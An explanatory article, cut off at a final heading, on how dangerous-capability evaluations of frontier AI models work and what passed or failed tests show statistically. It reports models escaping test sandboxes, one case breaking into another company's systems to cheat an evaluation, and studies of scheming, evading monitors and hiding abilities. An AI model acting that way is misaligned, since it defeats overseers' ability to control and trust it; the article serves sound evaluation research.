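# What dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models show, and why uncertain results are worth publishing

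## What these evaluations are and how their results are used

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do something that would contribute to severe harm. Developers and outside bodies run them mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. These tests are needed because training on very large amounts of text and code produces skills that nobody specifically asked for. For example, a model that has learned to repair software has also learned much of what it takes to break into it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by an association of developers, most testing concerns three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; attacks on computer systems; and AI research by AI systems themselves.

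### Origin of the practice

In March 2023 the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became the independent non-profit METR, reported testing GPT-4 and an early Claude for self-proliferation, the ability of a model to copy itself, earn money and keep running without human help. Two months later *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine capabilities worth testing, from cyber-offence and weapons acquisition to long-horizon planning, and proposed that the results should govern how developers train, release and secure their models. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the proposal into working tests in 2024, according to *FUSE* (2026), a framework for combining such tests. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had published the first company policies that tie test results to safeguards, and Google DeepMind followed with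 its own. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong said that DeepMind's early tests included hacking puzzles written for entertainment and training, and that the company still lacked tests hard enough to justify drastic action if a model passed them.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, while a propensity is what it tends to do when left to act. The two can move in opposite directions. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, at finding software flaws and, at least under test, much less inclined to break out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Mozilla, which used the model to search the Firefox browser for bugs, reported that it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. Anthropic also placed the model in more than 1,800 scenarios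 inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. It could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

Some tests measure only propensity, which is what a model is inclined to do. *PropensityBench* (2025), for example, tests propensity in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, areas that capability tests also cover. Capability is worth measuring separately because, in cases of misuse, the malicious user supplies the intention, and the model's own inclinations matter only insofar as it refuses to help. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would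 be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend.

Risk also depends on the world outside the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an attacker on a ladder below a gate. Some rungs are already in place (money, training, materials, staff), AI can add a few, and the rest stay missing. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but a person who has no centrifuges is hardly any closer to a bomb. The same explanation could be very useful to a state with a civilian nuclear programme. On this view, an impressive skill counts as a dangerous capability only if it weakens a constraint that was holding somebody back.

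### Four kinds of test

The easiest evaluation to run is a question set with an answer key. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could interest a malicious actor. It is called a proxy because it tests knowledge related to the truly hazardous material rather than the material itself. A developer can run such a set quickly, repeat it during training and compare one model with the next. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that automated tests like these often give an incomplete view of what a model can do. And once the leading models all score near the top, developers can no longer use the set to tell them apart.

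Agent tasks test whether the model can do the work when given a computer, tools and a goal. Software around the model, called the scaffold, lets it act in many steps. OpenAI tested its GPT-6.2 models this way on security holes disclosed between June and August 2026 in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, V8. To succeed, the model had to achieve arbitrary code execution, which means making the target machine run any instructions the attacker chooses. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier.

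Unlike either of these kinds of evaluation, an uplift trial involves the people who would use the model. It measures how much better they do at a task with the model than with other resources alone, usually by giving one group the model and another only the internet. In a study that CSIS attributes to the UK AI Security Institute's work, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery, the laboratory production of live virus. How much this raises the success rate depends on the starting rate. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the share to about 34%; if 50% succeed, it raises the share to about 82%. Someone with a written protocol would still have to carry it out in a laboratory. A separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect of AI on whether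 they completed a multi-stage procedure. That trial used models from the middle of 2025, and the models available at the end of 2026 are considerably stronger.

The last kind is open-ended expert probing, in which specialists work with the model on a broad problem and other specialists judge the results. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept citing literature of only shallow relevance and overrating the novelty of small variations. A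 question set would probably not have revealed those weaknesses. However, the results of expert probing depend on a few people and their opinions about what they could have done without the model.

### Who runs the tests, and where the results appear

Developers do most of the testing themselves. In November 2026, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of it was still done inside the companies. This makes practical sense because a developer's staff have the deepest access to the model and know best how to set it up. But they also work for the company that wants to sell it, which is the obvious argument for outside testers.

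Governments do some of this testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body of the British government, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR and Frontier Design. Commercial firms also run tests. The security company Irregular had GPT-6.2 Astra look for unknown flaws in widely used systems, and the model found and exploited several, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with developers, and the other three, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, had no company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, but it relies on companies for access to unreleased models and for the computing power the tests use.

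Most results reach the public in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. A card covers more than dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), health advice, alignment and the monitoring of the model's reasoning before its chapter on dangerous capabilities begins on page 71. Anthropic also periodically publishes a document that uses the evidence to argue for an overall level of risk. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment in a series of numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the limitations of that case. METR also publishes reports, so a reader can sometimes compare an outsider's account with the developer's.

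### Thresholds, safeguards and release

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Developers write thresholds in words and fix them before they test the model. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI grades models as "High" or "Critical" in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its biological tests into those for the High threshold, those for Critical, and those labelled informational.

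The Frontier Model Forum arranges several ways to argue that a model falls below a threshold by how much effort they take. A developer can show that the new model is no more capable than an older one already judged safe to release. If it can't show that, it can test for a specific bottleneck, a skill that experts think an attacker would lack and the model would have to supply. For example, if novices get stuck on laboratory work, the developer can test whether the model gets them through it. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack and compare the results with and without the model. In practice these methods overlap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses both a comparison and a bottleneck, reporting that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model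 below CB-2.

Developers usually respond to a crossed threshold by restricting how the model can be used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the underlying model at CB-1 and below CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". Anthropic then released that model in two forms. Fable 5.1 went to the general public with classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block the risky ones. Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, went only to vetted users. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity but still released them, with tighter default limits on risky requests. The company acknowledges that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for security work that its rules permit. Shevlane and colleagues had also envisaged stronger responses, including a delay or a halt in training. Some policies also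 require a second assessment after the safeguards are in place and before release.

Deciding whether results cross a threshold takes a good deal of judgement. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered CB-2, but he agrees with the company's decision on that threshold and thinks the method mostly leads to good decisions. Two careful readers can apply written criteria like these to the same scores and disagree. A numerical cut-off would reduce such disagreement, but the decision would then rest on one test that may measure the wrong thing.

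### The chain from a score to a risk

Deciding on safeguards from a test result means inferring the model's ability under test conditions from its score, then its ability under an attacker's best effort, then the uplift it would give a real person, and finally the risk. OpenAI's browser test, which had a result of 53.5%, is a convenient example.

That figure measures the model's ability to exploit browser flaws only if the model succeeded by exploiting the flaws and was trying in the attempts it failed. The first assumption can be false. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

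Attackers need not accept the test conditions. They can add tools, spend more on computing or try again. How much trying again would help can't be determined from the average success rate alone. If the model had a 53.5% chance on every flaw and every attempt was independent, it would succeed at least once in three attempts about 90% of the time. But the average would be the same if the model always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, and then repetition would not help. It also matters how far the evaluators went with elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability.

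Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. A professional who writes browser exploits might save a few days of work. A beginner might gain far more, or might not know what to do with a working exploit. An uplift trial measures the effect of the model's help directly, which avoids some of the earlier inferences. However, its volunteers are not attackers, and a newer model has usually replaced the one tested by the time the results come out.

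Risk also depends on other factors. If *n* people attempt a certain attack in a year, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a success does harm *H*, then the expected harm is roughly *n* × *p* × *H*. A model can raise any of the three, since an easier attack may attract more people and a faster one may reach more victims. The browser score is mainly evidence about *p*, and only for targets that resemble the ones in the test. Infobae reports that no model succeeded against a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. The developer's safeguards also affect risk. Blocking most malicious requests, or giving defenders the model some weeks before everyone else, would lower the risk without changing the 53.5% score.

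## What a success and a failure each show

A model that completes a task under fair conditions can do that task. A model that fails may be unable to do it, or it may just need different tools, a different prompt or more tries. So a success is much stronger evidence that a model can do a task than a failure is that it can't.

Two simulated computer networks provide examples of a success and a failure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses them to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack rather than solve a single puzzle. One, called The Last Ones, represents a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. This shows that the model can take over a network like this one. The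 seven failed attempts don't weaken that conclusion, because an attacker who can start again needs only one success.

Cooling Tower, the other network, simulates an industrial control system, and Mythos Preview did not complete it. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the model got stuck on the ordinary IT systems, so the test showed little about what it could have done to the industrial equipment. About a month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model), which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The first result may have been accurate for the earlier checkpoint, but a conclusion that Anthropic's models could not attack industrial systems would have been wrong within weeks.

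Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a demonstrated capability as a lower bound on what the model can do and on what safeguards must cover. A success doesn't establish how well the model would do in other settings. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but it may do better or worse on the tasks involved in a real attack. If the model cheated, its success is evidence of a different ability from the one being tested.

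### The rule-out argument

A rule-out claim is a claim, based on test results, that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the procedure that leads to such claims. Evaluators list the ways in which a model could cause harm. For each they design a proxy task, a safer task that stands in for the dangerous one, and try to get the model to do it. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or deals with the risk first. If it fails, the developer treats it as safe to release. Written out, the reasoning is:

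1. The evaluators have considered every way in which the model could cause severe harm.
2. A model that could cause harm in one of those ways could also do the matching proxy task.
3. A model that could do the proxy task would have done it in the test.
4. The model did none of the proxy tasks.
5. Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But evaluators observe only the failures. That they have covered the threats, chosen the right proxies and tried hard enough are assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and defend before outside experts. Small doubts add up here. Someone who is 90% sure of each of these three assumptions, with unrelated doubts about them, should be about 73% sure that all three hold. (This is not the probability that the model is safe. A harmless model remains harmless when the argument for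 its harmlessness is poor.)

Whether evaluators can cover the threats depends on whom they are guarding against. To cover misuse by people, they have to find every route an attacker would find. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be possible against amateurs but much harder against states, whose abilities are classified. When a model acts on its own, they expect it to be even harder to justify assuming that evaluators have covered the threats, because the model may notice routes that humans do not.

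A model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the task is necessary for the harm, and a developer can misjudge whether it is. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, experts might agree that thinking up new biological threats is a bottleneck, but a model that fails a test of this might still help a weapons project in ways that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that each fail the test alone, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out.

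The assumption that evaluators tried hard enough has often been wrong. In 2024, for example, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting one class of memory error from 5% to 71%. To assess misuse, however, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than attackers will. They have some advantages over attackers, such as access to versions without safety training, but these mostly disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

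In 2025, Google DeepMind published a rule-out argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) assessed whether the test results were more likely if each claim was true than if it was false. They concluded that the failures gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support to the broad claim that it lacks them in the sense that matters in use.

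The reviewers' reasons were specific to the tasks. One task required the model to cover up its own misbehaviour from start to finish, and another required it to word forbidden content so that a monitoring program missed it. A model with excellent stealth should do well at both, so poor performance is some evidence that a model lacks it. Failure on a long strategic task was much weaker evidence, because a model that plans badly would fail it however stealthy it was. The reviewers also doubted that serious harm requires stealth at all. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had hidden anything. The crash shows that ordinary oversight can let through one very damaging change, but because it was an accident, it does not show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose.

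### Whether warning signs come first

Developers also rely on failed tests when they go on to train a stronger model. To do so, they must assume that milder abilities, called precursors, appear before the dangerous one, and early enough for somebody to act. For example, a model will probably master basic programming before it can write code with a well-hidden back door.

Barnett and Thiergart break this assumption into parts. The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous ability, and the tests must reveal the precursor. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability, measured in computing power, must be wide enough for the next round of tests to fall inside it. Evaluators must also track everything that makes models stronger, including data and algorithms, and forecast the effect correctly. Barnett and Thiergart consider the tracking feasible if developers report honestly, but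 they find the rest hard or impossible to justify today.

The scheme can fail if the gap is shorter than the interval between tests. It can also fail if a third factor produces both abilities at the same time, or if a breakthrough, which could be as modest as a better way of prompting, improves everything at once.

AISI's networks offer some mixed evidence on this. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, against 22 for Mythos Preview, so anyone who followed the step counts had reason to expect a complete takeover. On Cooling Tower, the report of a complete attack came only about a month after the report of a model stuck on basic IT systems. No model could complete any of AISI's separate set of expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73%.

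So the warning signs came first where an attack consists of many steps, since partial progress is then almost bound to be visible. Barnett and Thiergart call the assumptions behind the approach unjustifiable, which seems too strong for abilities of this kind. But an ability that depends on a single insight may give no warning, and a month is little time to build safeguards. The timing matters most for a model that might act against its developers. If the concern is misuse, a developer can test the finished model and decline to release it, but a misaligned model may already be dangerous during training and use inside the company.

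### What a run of failures says about the success rate

How much a series of failures shows can be worked out exactly if the runs are independent and the model has the same chance of success, *p*, in each. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

At any higher rate, the evaluators would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

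| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 3 | 63% | not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the condition for calling a success rate practically zero. To claim that the rate is below a level *ε*, with a 5% risk of error, evaluators need at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *ε*) failures in a row, which is 29 for a level of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Doctors have long had the same problem with complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the classic warning that zero events do not mean zero risk.

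The bound is less reassuring when attackers can retry. After ten failures, the upper bound is 26%, and at that rate an attacker who made ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, *n* failed runs cannot rule out a success chance of up to 95% for an attacker who also gets *n* tries. Evaluators would need 285 failures in a row to show, at the same confidence level, that an attacker with ten tries has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. That many runs may be feasible for short questions, but is much harder for an attack that takes a skilled human 20 hours.

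The asymmetry between success and failure applies to whether an ability exists, but it need not hold for how often something happens. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) studies tests in which evaluators send a model hostile prompts and count the harmful answers. Suppose evaluators want to know whether the rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%. With 520 prompts, a clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence (on a logarithmic scale) as a single harmful answer among the 520, because about five harmful answers would be normal at the 1% rate. For rare harms, a single harmful answer carries more evidence than a clean result. If the true rate is one in a thousand, 520 prompts produce no harmful answer 59% of the time, so a clean result is hardly surprising. These rates are assumed for the calculation, not measured from any model.

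### The chance that the test missed a real ability

The upper bound accounts for bad luck within one set-up, but not for a set-up that hides the ability every time. A hundred failures with a badly chosen tool show that the model rarely succeeds with that tool, and perhaps little more. Evaluators therefore need to estimate how often the whole test misses an ability the model has.

Suppose that before the test there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability, and that a model without it never passes. Think of 1,000 such models, of which 300 have the ability. If the test misses a real ability 40% of the time, 120 of those 300 fail, along with all 700 that lack it. That makes 820 failures, of which 120 come from capable models, or about 15%. If the test misses only 5%, then 15 capable models fail along with the 700, and the share is about 2%. With a prior probability *P* and a miss rate *m*,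 the chance that a model has the ability despite failing is:

*Pm* / (*Pm* + 1 − *P*)

On these assumptions, a pass on either test raises the chance that the model has the ability from 30% to 100%. (If models without the ability passed 2% of the time by cheating, a pass on the weaker test would raise it to about 93%.) How much a failure shows depends almost entirely on the test's miss rate, so the same written result, "the model did not succeed", can leave a chance of one in seven or one in fifty that the model has the ability.

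The final probability also depends on the starting one. After a failure on the weaker test, an evaluator who began at 5% would end at about 2%, as would someone who began at 30% and used the stronger test. An evaluator who began at 60% would still be at 38% after the weaker test. When a developer concludes from a failed test that a model probably lacks an ability, much of the confidence may therefore come from the developer's prior belief. Readers who began with a different belief have no reason to share that confidence.

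If a model fails a second test, that is further evidence that it lacks the ability only if the two tests would miss the ability for different reasons. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability, and each test independently misses it 40% of the time when it is present. Failing one test lowers the chance to about 15%, and failing both lowers it to about 6%. If both tests would miss the ability for the same reason, such as the lack of a tool the model needs, the chance stays at about 15% after the second failure.

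Evaluators can't determine the miss rate from the failed test itself. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability, on which evaluators can measure how often their procedure brings it out. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate. Even if the procedure detected the ability in ten independent trials out of ten, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be 26%, by the same arithmetic as before. With a prior of 30%, a failed test could then leave a 10% chance that the tested model has the ability. The control also has to resemble the model under test. If the new model hides what it can do and the reference model does not, the measured miss rate will be too low.

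### Few tasks, related tasks and repeated runs

Published error bars often make small test sets look more informative than they are. Evaluators usually compute them from the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that these error bars can be badly wrong with fewer than a few hundred data points, both for a single model and for a comparison between two. The problem is clearest when a model fails every task. The usual formula for the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. If a model fails all ten tasks, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, although success rates of up to 26% remain consistent with the data. For three successes in ten attempts, as on The Last Ones, an exact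 method gives a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%.

The calculations so far also assume that results are independent, which is often false. Nine of the eleven tasks in DeepMind's test of situational awareness required the model to realise that it could not finish without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers declined to count the tasks as eleven independent results. A model that misses this once will probably miss it in all nine tasks, and those failures are weak evidence about other forms of situational awareness.

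Statisticians correct for such families of tasks with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is now the number of tasks in a family and *ρ* the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives roughly how many independent tasks they are worth. Kaur shows that even a slight correlation matters. With 25 tasks to a family and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 100 tasks are worth about 29 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that, on two popular question sets, allowing for related questions could make the standard error more than three times as large, which is equivalent to having less than a ninth as many questions.

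Repeating a task may add little or no evidence about how a model would do on other tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks ten times each and never succeeds. If the 100 runs were independent draws from everything an attacker might try, the upper bound on its success rate would be 3%. But if success depends only on the task, the runs amount to ten results, and the bound is 26%. The true bound is usually somewhere between the two. Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each in response to the last answer, has run only one trial. Repetition is still the right way to learn how reliably a model does a particular task.

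Reports do not always say which unit they count. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. But it collected five responses to each prompt, and as Kaur points out, readers cannot calculate from the published figures what share of all responses was harmful, even though users receive responses.

### The claims that survive

The safest claim evaluators can make is that a model did a particular task, with particular tools and within a particular budget. They can make this claim once they have checked that the success is genuine and have reproduced it. A small sample doesn't undermine the claim, but it does limit what they can say about reliability. For instance, one success in ten attempts rules out a success rate of zero but is consistent with rates below 1%.

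Comparisons can also be reliable when both models get the same tasks, tools and budget. If the tasks are somewhat too hard or the prompts somewhat clumsy, both models score lower, and part of the error cancels. Some error remains because a scaffold tuned for an older model may suit the new one badly. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends comparing models at similar stages of development and checking that neither has trained on the test. A comparison with an older model that the developer judged safe is only as reliable as that judgement.

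Chance affects comparisons more than readers may expect. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the earlier one in three of ten. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty attempts, the newer checkpoint would get six or more about 18% of the time. Evaluators would need about 42 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. These results are therefore only weak evidence of improvement, and the case that the newer checkpoint is stronger also rests on its other results.

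When a model fails a task, its developer can make a bounded claim about its success rate under the conditions tested. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, which is true if the bounds must cover any set-up that somebody may yet invent. But if the model fails 30 independent attempts with a stated scaffold and token budget, the developer can say that its success rate under those conditions is below 10% at 95% confidence. This claim becomes useful evidence about misuse if the developer can also give the miss rate from a positive control and explain why likely attackers would not do better than the evaluators.

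Claims based on an evaluation need to include the test conditions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that tests may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will have. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or treating results as valid only for a limited time, since outsiders often find ways to get better performance from a model within months of its release.

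## How elicitation effort changes the result

Two teams can give the same model the same tasks and report very different scores because one worked harder to bring out what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets on a test and the score it would have got with better elicitation. Evaluators can narrow the gap by removing the model's refusals, improving the prompts, adding tools, building a better scaffold, raising the token budget, training the model further or letting it try again. This can take anywhere from minutes for a new prompt to weeks for further training.

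### The means of elicitation

Developers train the models they release to refuse dangerous requests, and most tests count a refusal as a failure. A model that refuses 40% of the tasks in a test and solves half of the rest will score 30%, even if it could solve half of all of them. Evaluators therefore prefer a version without refusal training, which developers call a helpful-only model. Outside evaluators can use one only if the developer agrees. Otherwise, they have to disguise the tasks or use jailbreaks, and a failure may then be due to the disguise. Refusals are less of a problem in tests of AI research, where most tasks look like ordinary programming and are unlikely to trigger them.

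Better prompts mostly prevent failures unrelated to the skill being tested. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of developers' reports from 2025, mentions models that give up too early or put the answer in the wrong format. Real users would notice and fix such problems. An evaluator can do the same by specifying the format, showing a worked example or telling the model to keep going.

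Tools raise scores by letting a model act and check its work. Without tools, a model asked to exploit a software flaw has to write the whole attack from reading the code alone. If it has a command line, it can run the attack, read the error message and correct the mistake. With a debugger, it can also look up where a value is stored in memory instead of guessing.

A scaffold is software that passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results and controls what the model sees next. On long tasks, the record of earlier steps outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, so many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the older steps with a summary. A scaffold can also split a job into stages or have a second copy of the model review the first one's work. In 2024, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one class of memory error from 5% to 71% without any change to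 the model.

A larger token budget gives the model time to explore, abandon a bad approach and start again, but this helps only if the model can use the time. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that until recently many models soon lost track of what they had done or could not recover from errors, so a larger budget mostly prolonged their failed attempts. Elicitation methods also depend on each other. For example, ten million tokens are of little use to a model whose scaffold cannot summarise earlier work.

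Further training changes the model itself. Evaluators give it examples of similar tasks with good solutions, or let it practise and reward its successes. This can remove refusals and teach the model the test's format and tools, and it may bring out abilities that no prompt can. But it can also teach new abilities, so if a model passes a chemistry test after training on thousands of chemistry procedures, evaluators can't easily tell whether it had the ability before. That may not matter much for assessing misuse risk, because if attackers could do the same training, the trained model's score is the relevant one. Attackers can do this training if the developer has published the model's weights. If they can use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer decides whether to allow it.

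### Repeated attempts and pass@k

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, 65% in ten and 96% in thirty.

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they estimate pass@*k* from a larger number of attempts. If the model succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, they calculate how often a random selection of *k* of those attempts would contain a success:

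pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one success in ten attempts, pass@5 is 50%, because half of all selections of five include the successful attempt. Evaluators calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. If a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, its true pass@10 is 10%, but averaging the success rates before calculating pass@10 would give 65%.

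Whether to report one attempt or several depends on what the test is for. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts, because it expected that somebody could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. It later reported single attempts on its AI research tasks, as OpenAI did. A single attempt fairly measures the model's reliability, but it understates what an attacker who keeps trying could get, provided the attacker can tell which attempt worked. An attacker can easily check whether an exploit opened the target machine, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may have no way to pick the good one.

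### AISI's study of computing budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how scores change with the computing power a model is allowed to use while working on a task. The study, from AISI, compared six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. All six were released between May 2025 and March 2026, so none is among the strongest models today.

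The six models worked on five sets of tasks. In TerminalBench, models complete tasks on a command line, and in SWE-Bench Pro they make changes to real software. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many academic fields, and HealthBench contains medical conversations graded against criteria written by physicians. For cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's earlier runs, which included some of the same models. In those runs, ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text, and five had attempted The Last Ones, the simulated company network.

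In the main experiment, every model had the same simple scaffold, with compaction, and a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if three answers in a row meant the same thing. After each answer, the model learned whether the answer was right in half of the runs and received only a neutral acknowledgement in the other half. Each model made five runs per task under each condition, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs.

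The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget above the usual published limit, or above the highest one where published limits vary. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in the budget, because going from 16 million to 30 million tokens is proportionally a much smaller step than going from 64,000 to 5 million.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
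|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The raw gains from a larger budget were substantial on mathematics and specialist questions but very small on the other three tests. TerminalBench's usual budget is already large, so the study raised it only slightly, but the last column shows that scores rose almost as steeply over that short range as on FrontierMath. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the work, starts from a lower budget and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests between 1 and 10 million tokens. Both results can be right, because the published budgets for software tests were already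 large enough to produce most of the gain.

The gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the average gain was 11.7 points, plus or minus 11. That test had only twelve problems, and the developers' newer models may have seen them in training.

The low-budget scores may be slightly too low. McFadyen and colleagues obtained them from the same long runs, by checking which runs had succeeded by a given point. A model told at the start that it had few tokens might have used them more sparingly.

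### Where scores level off

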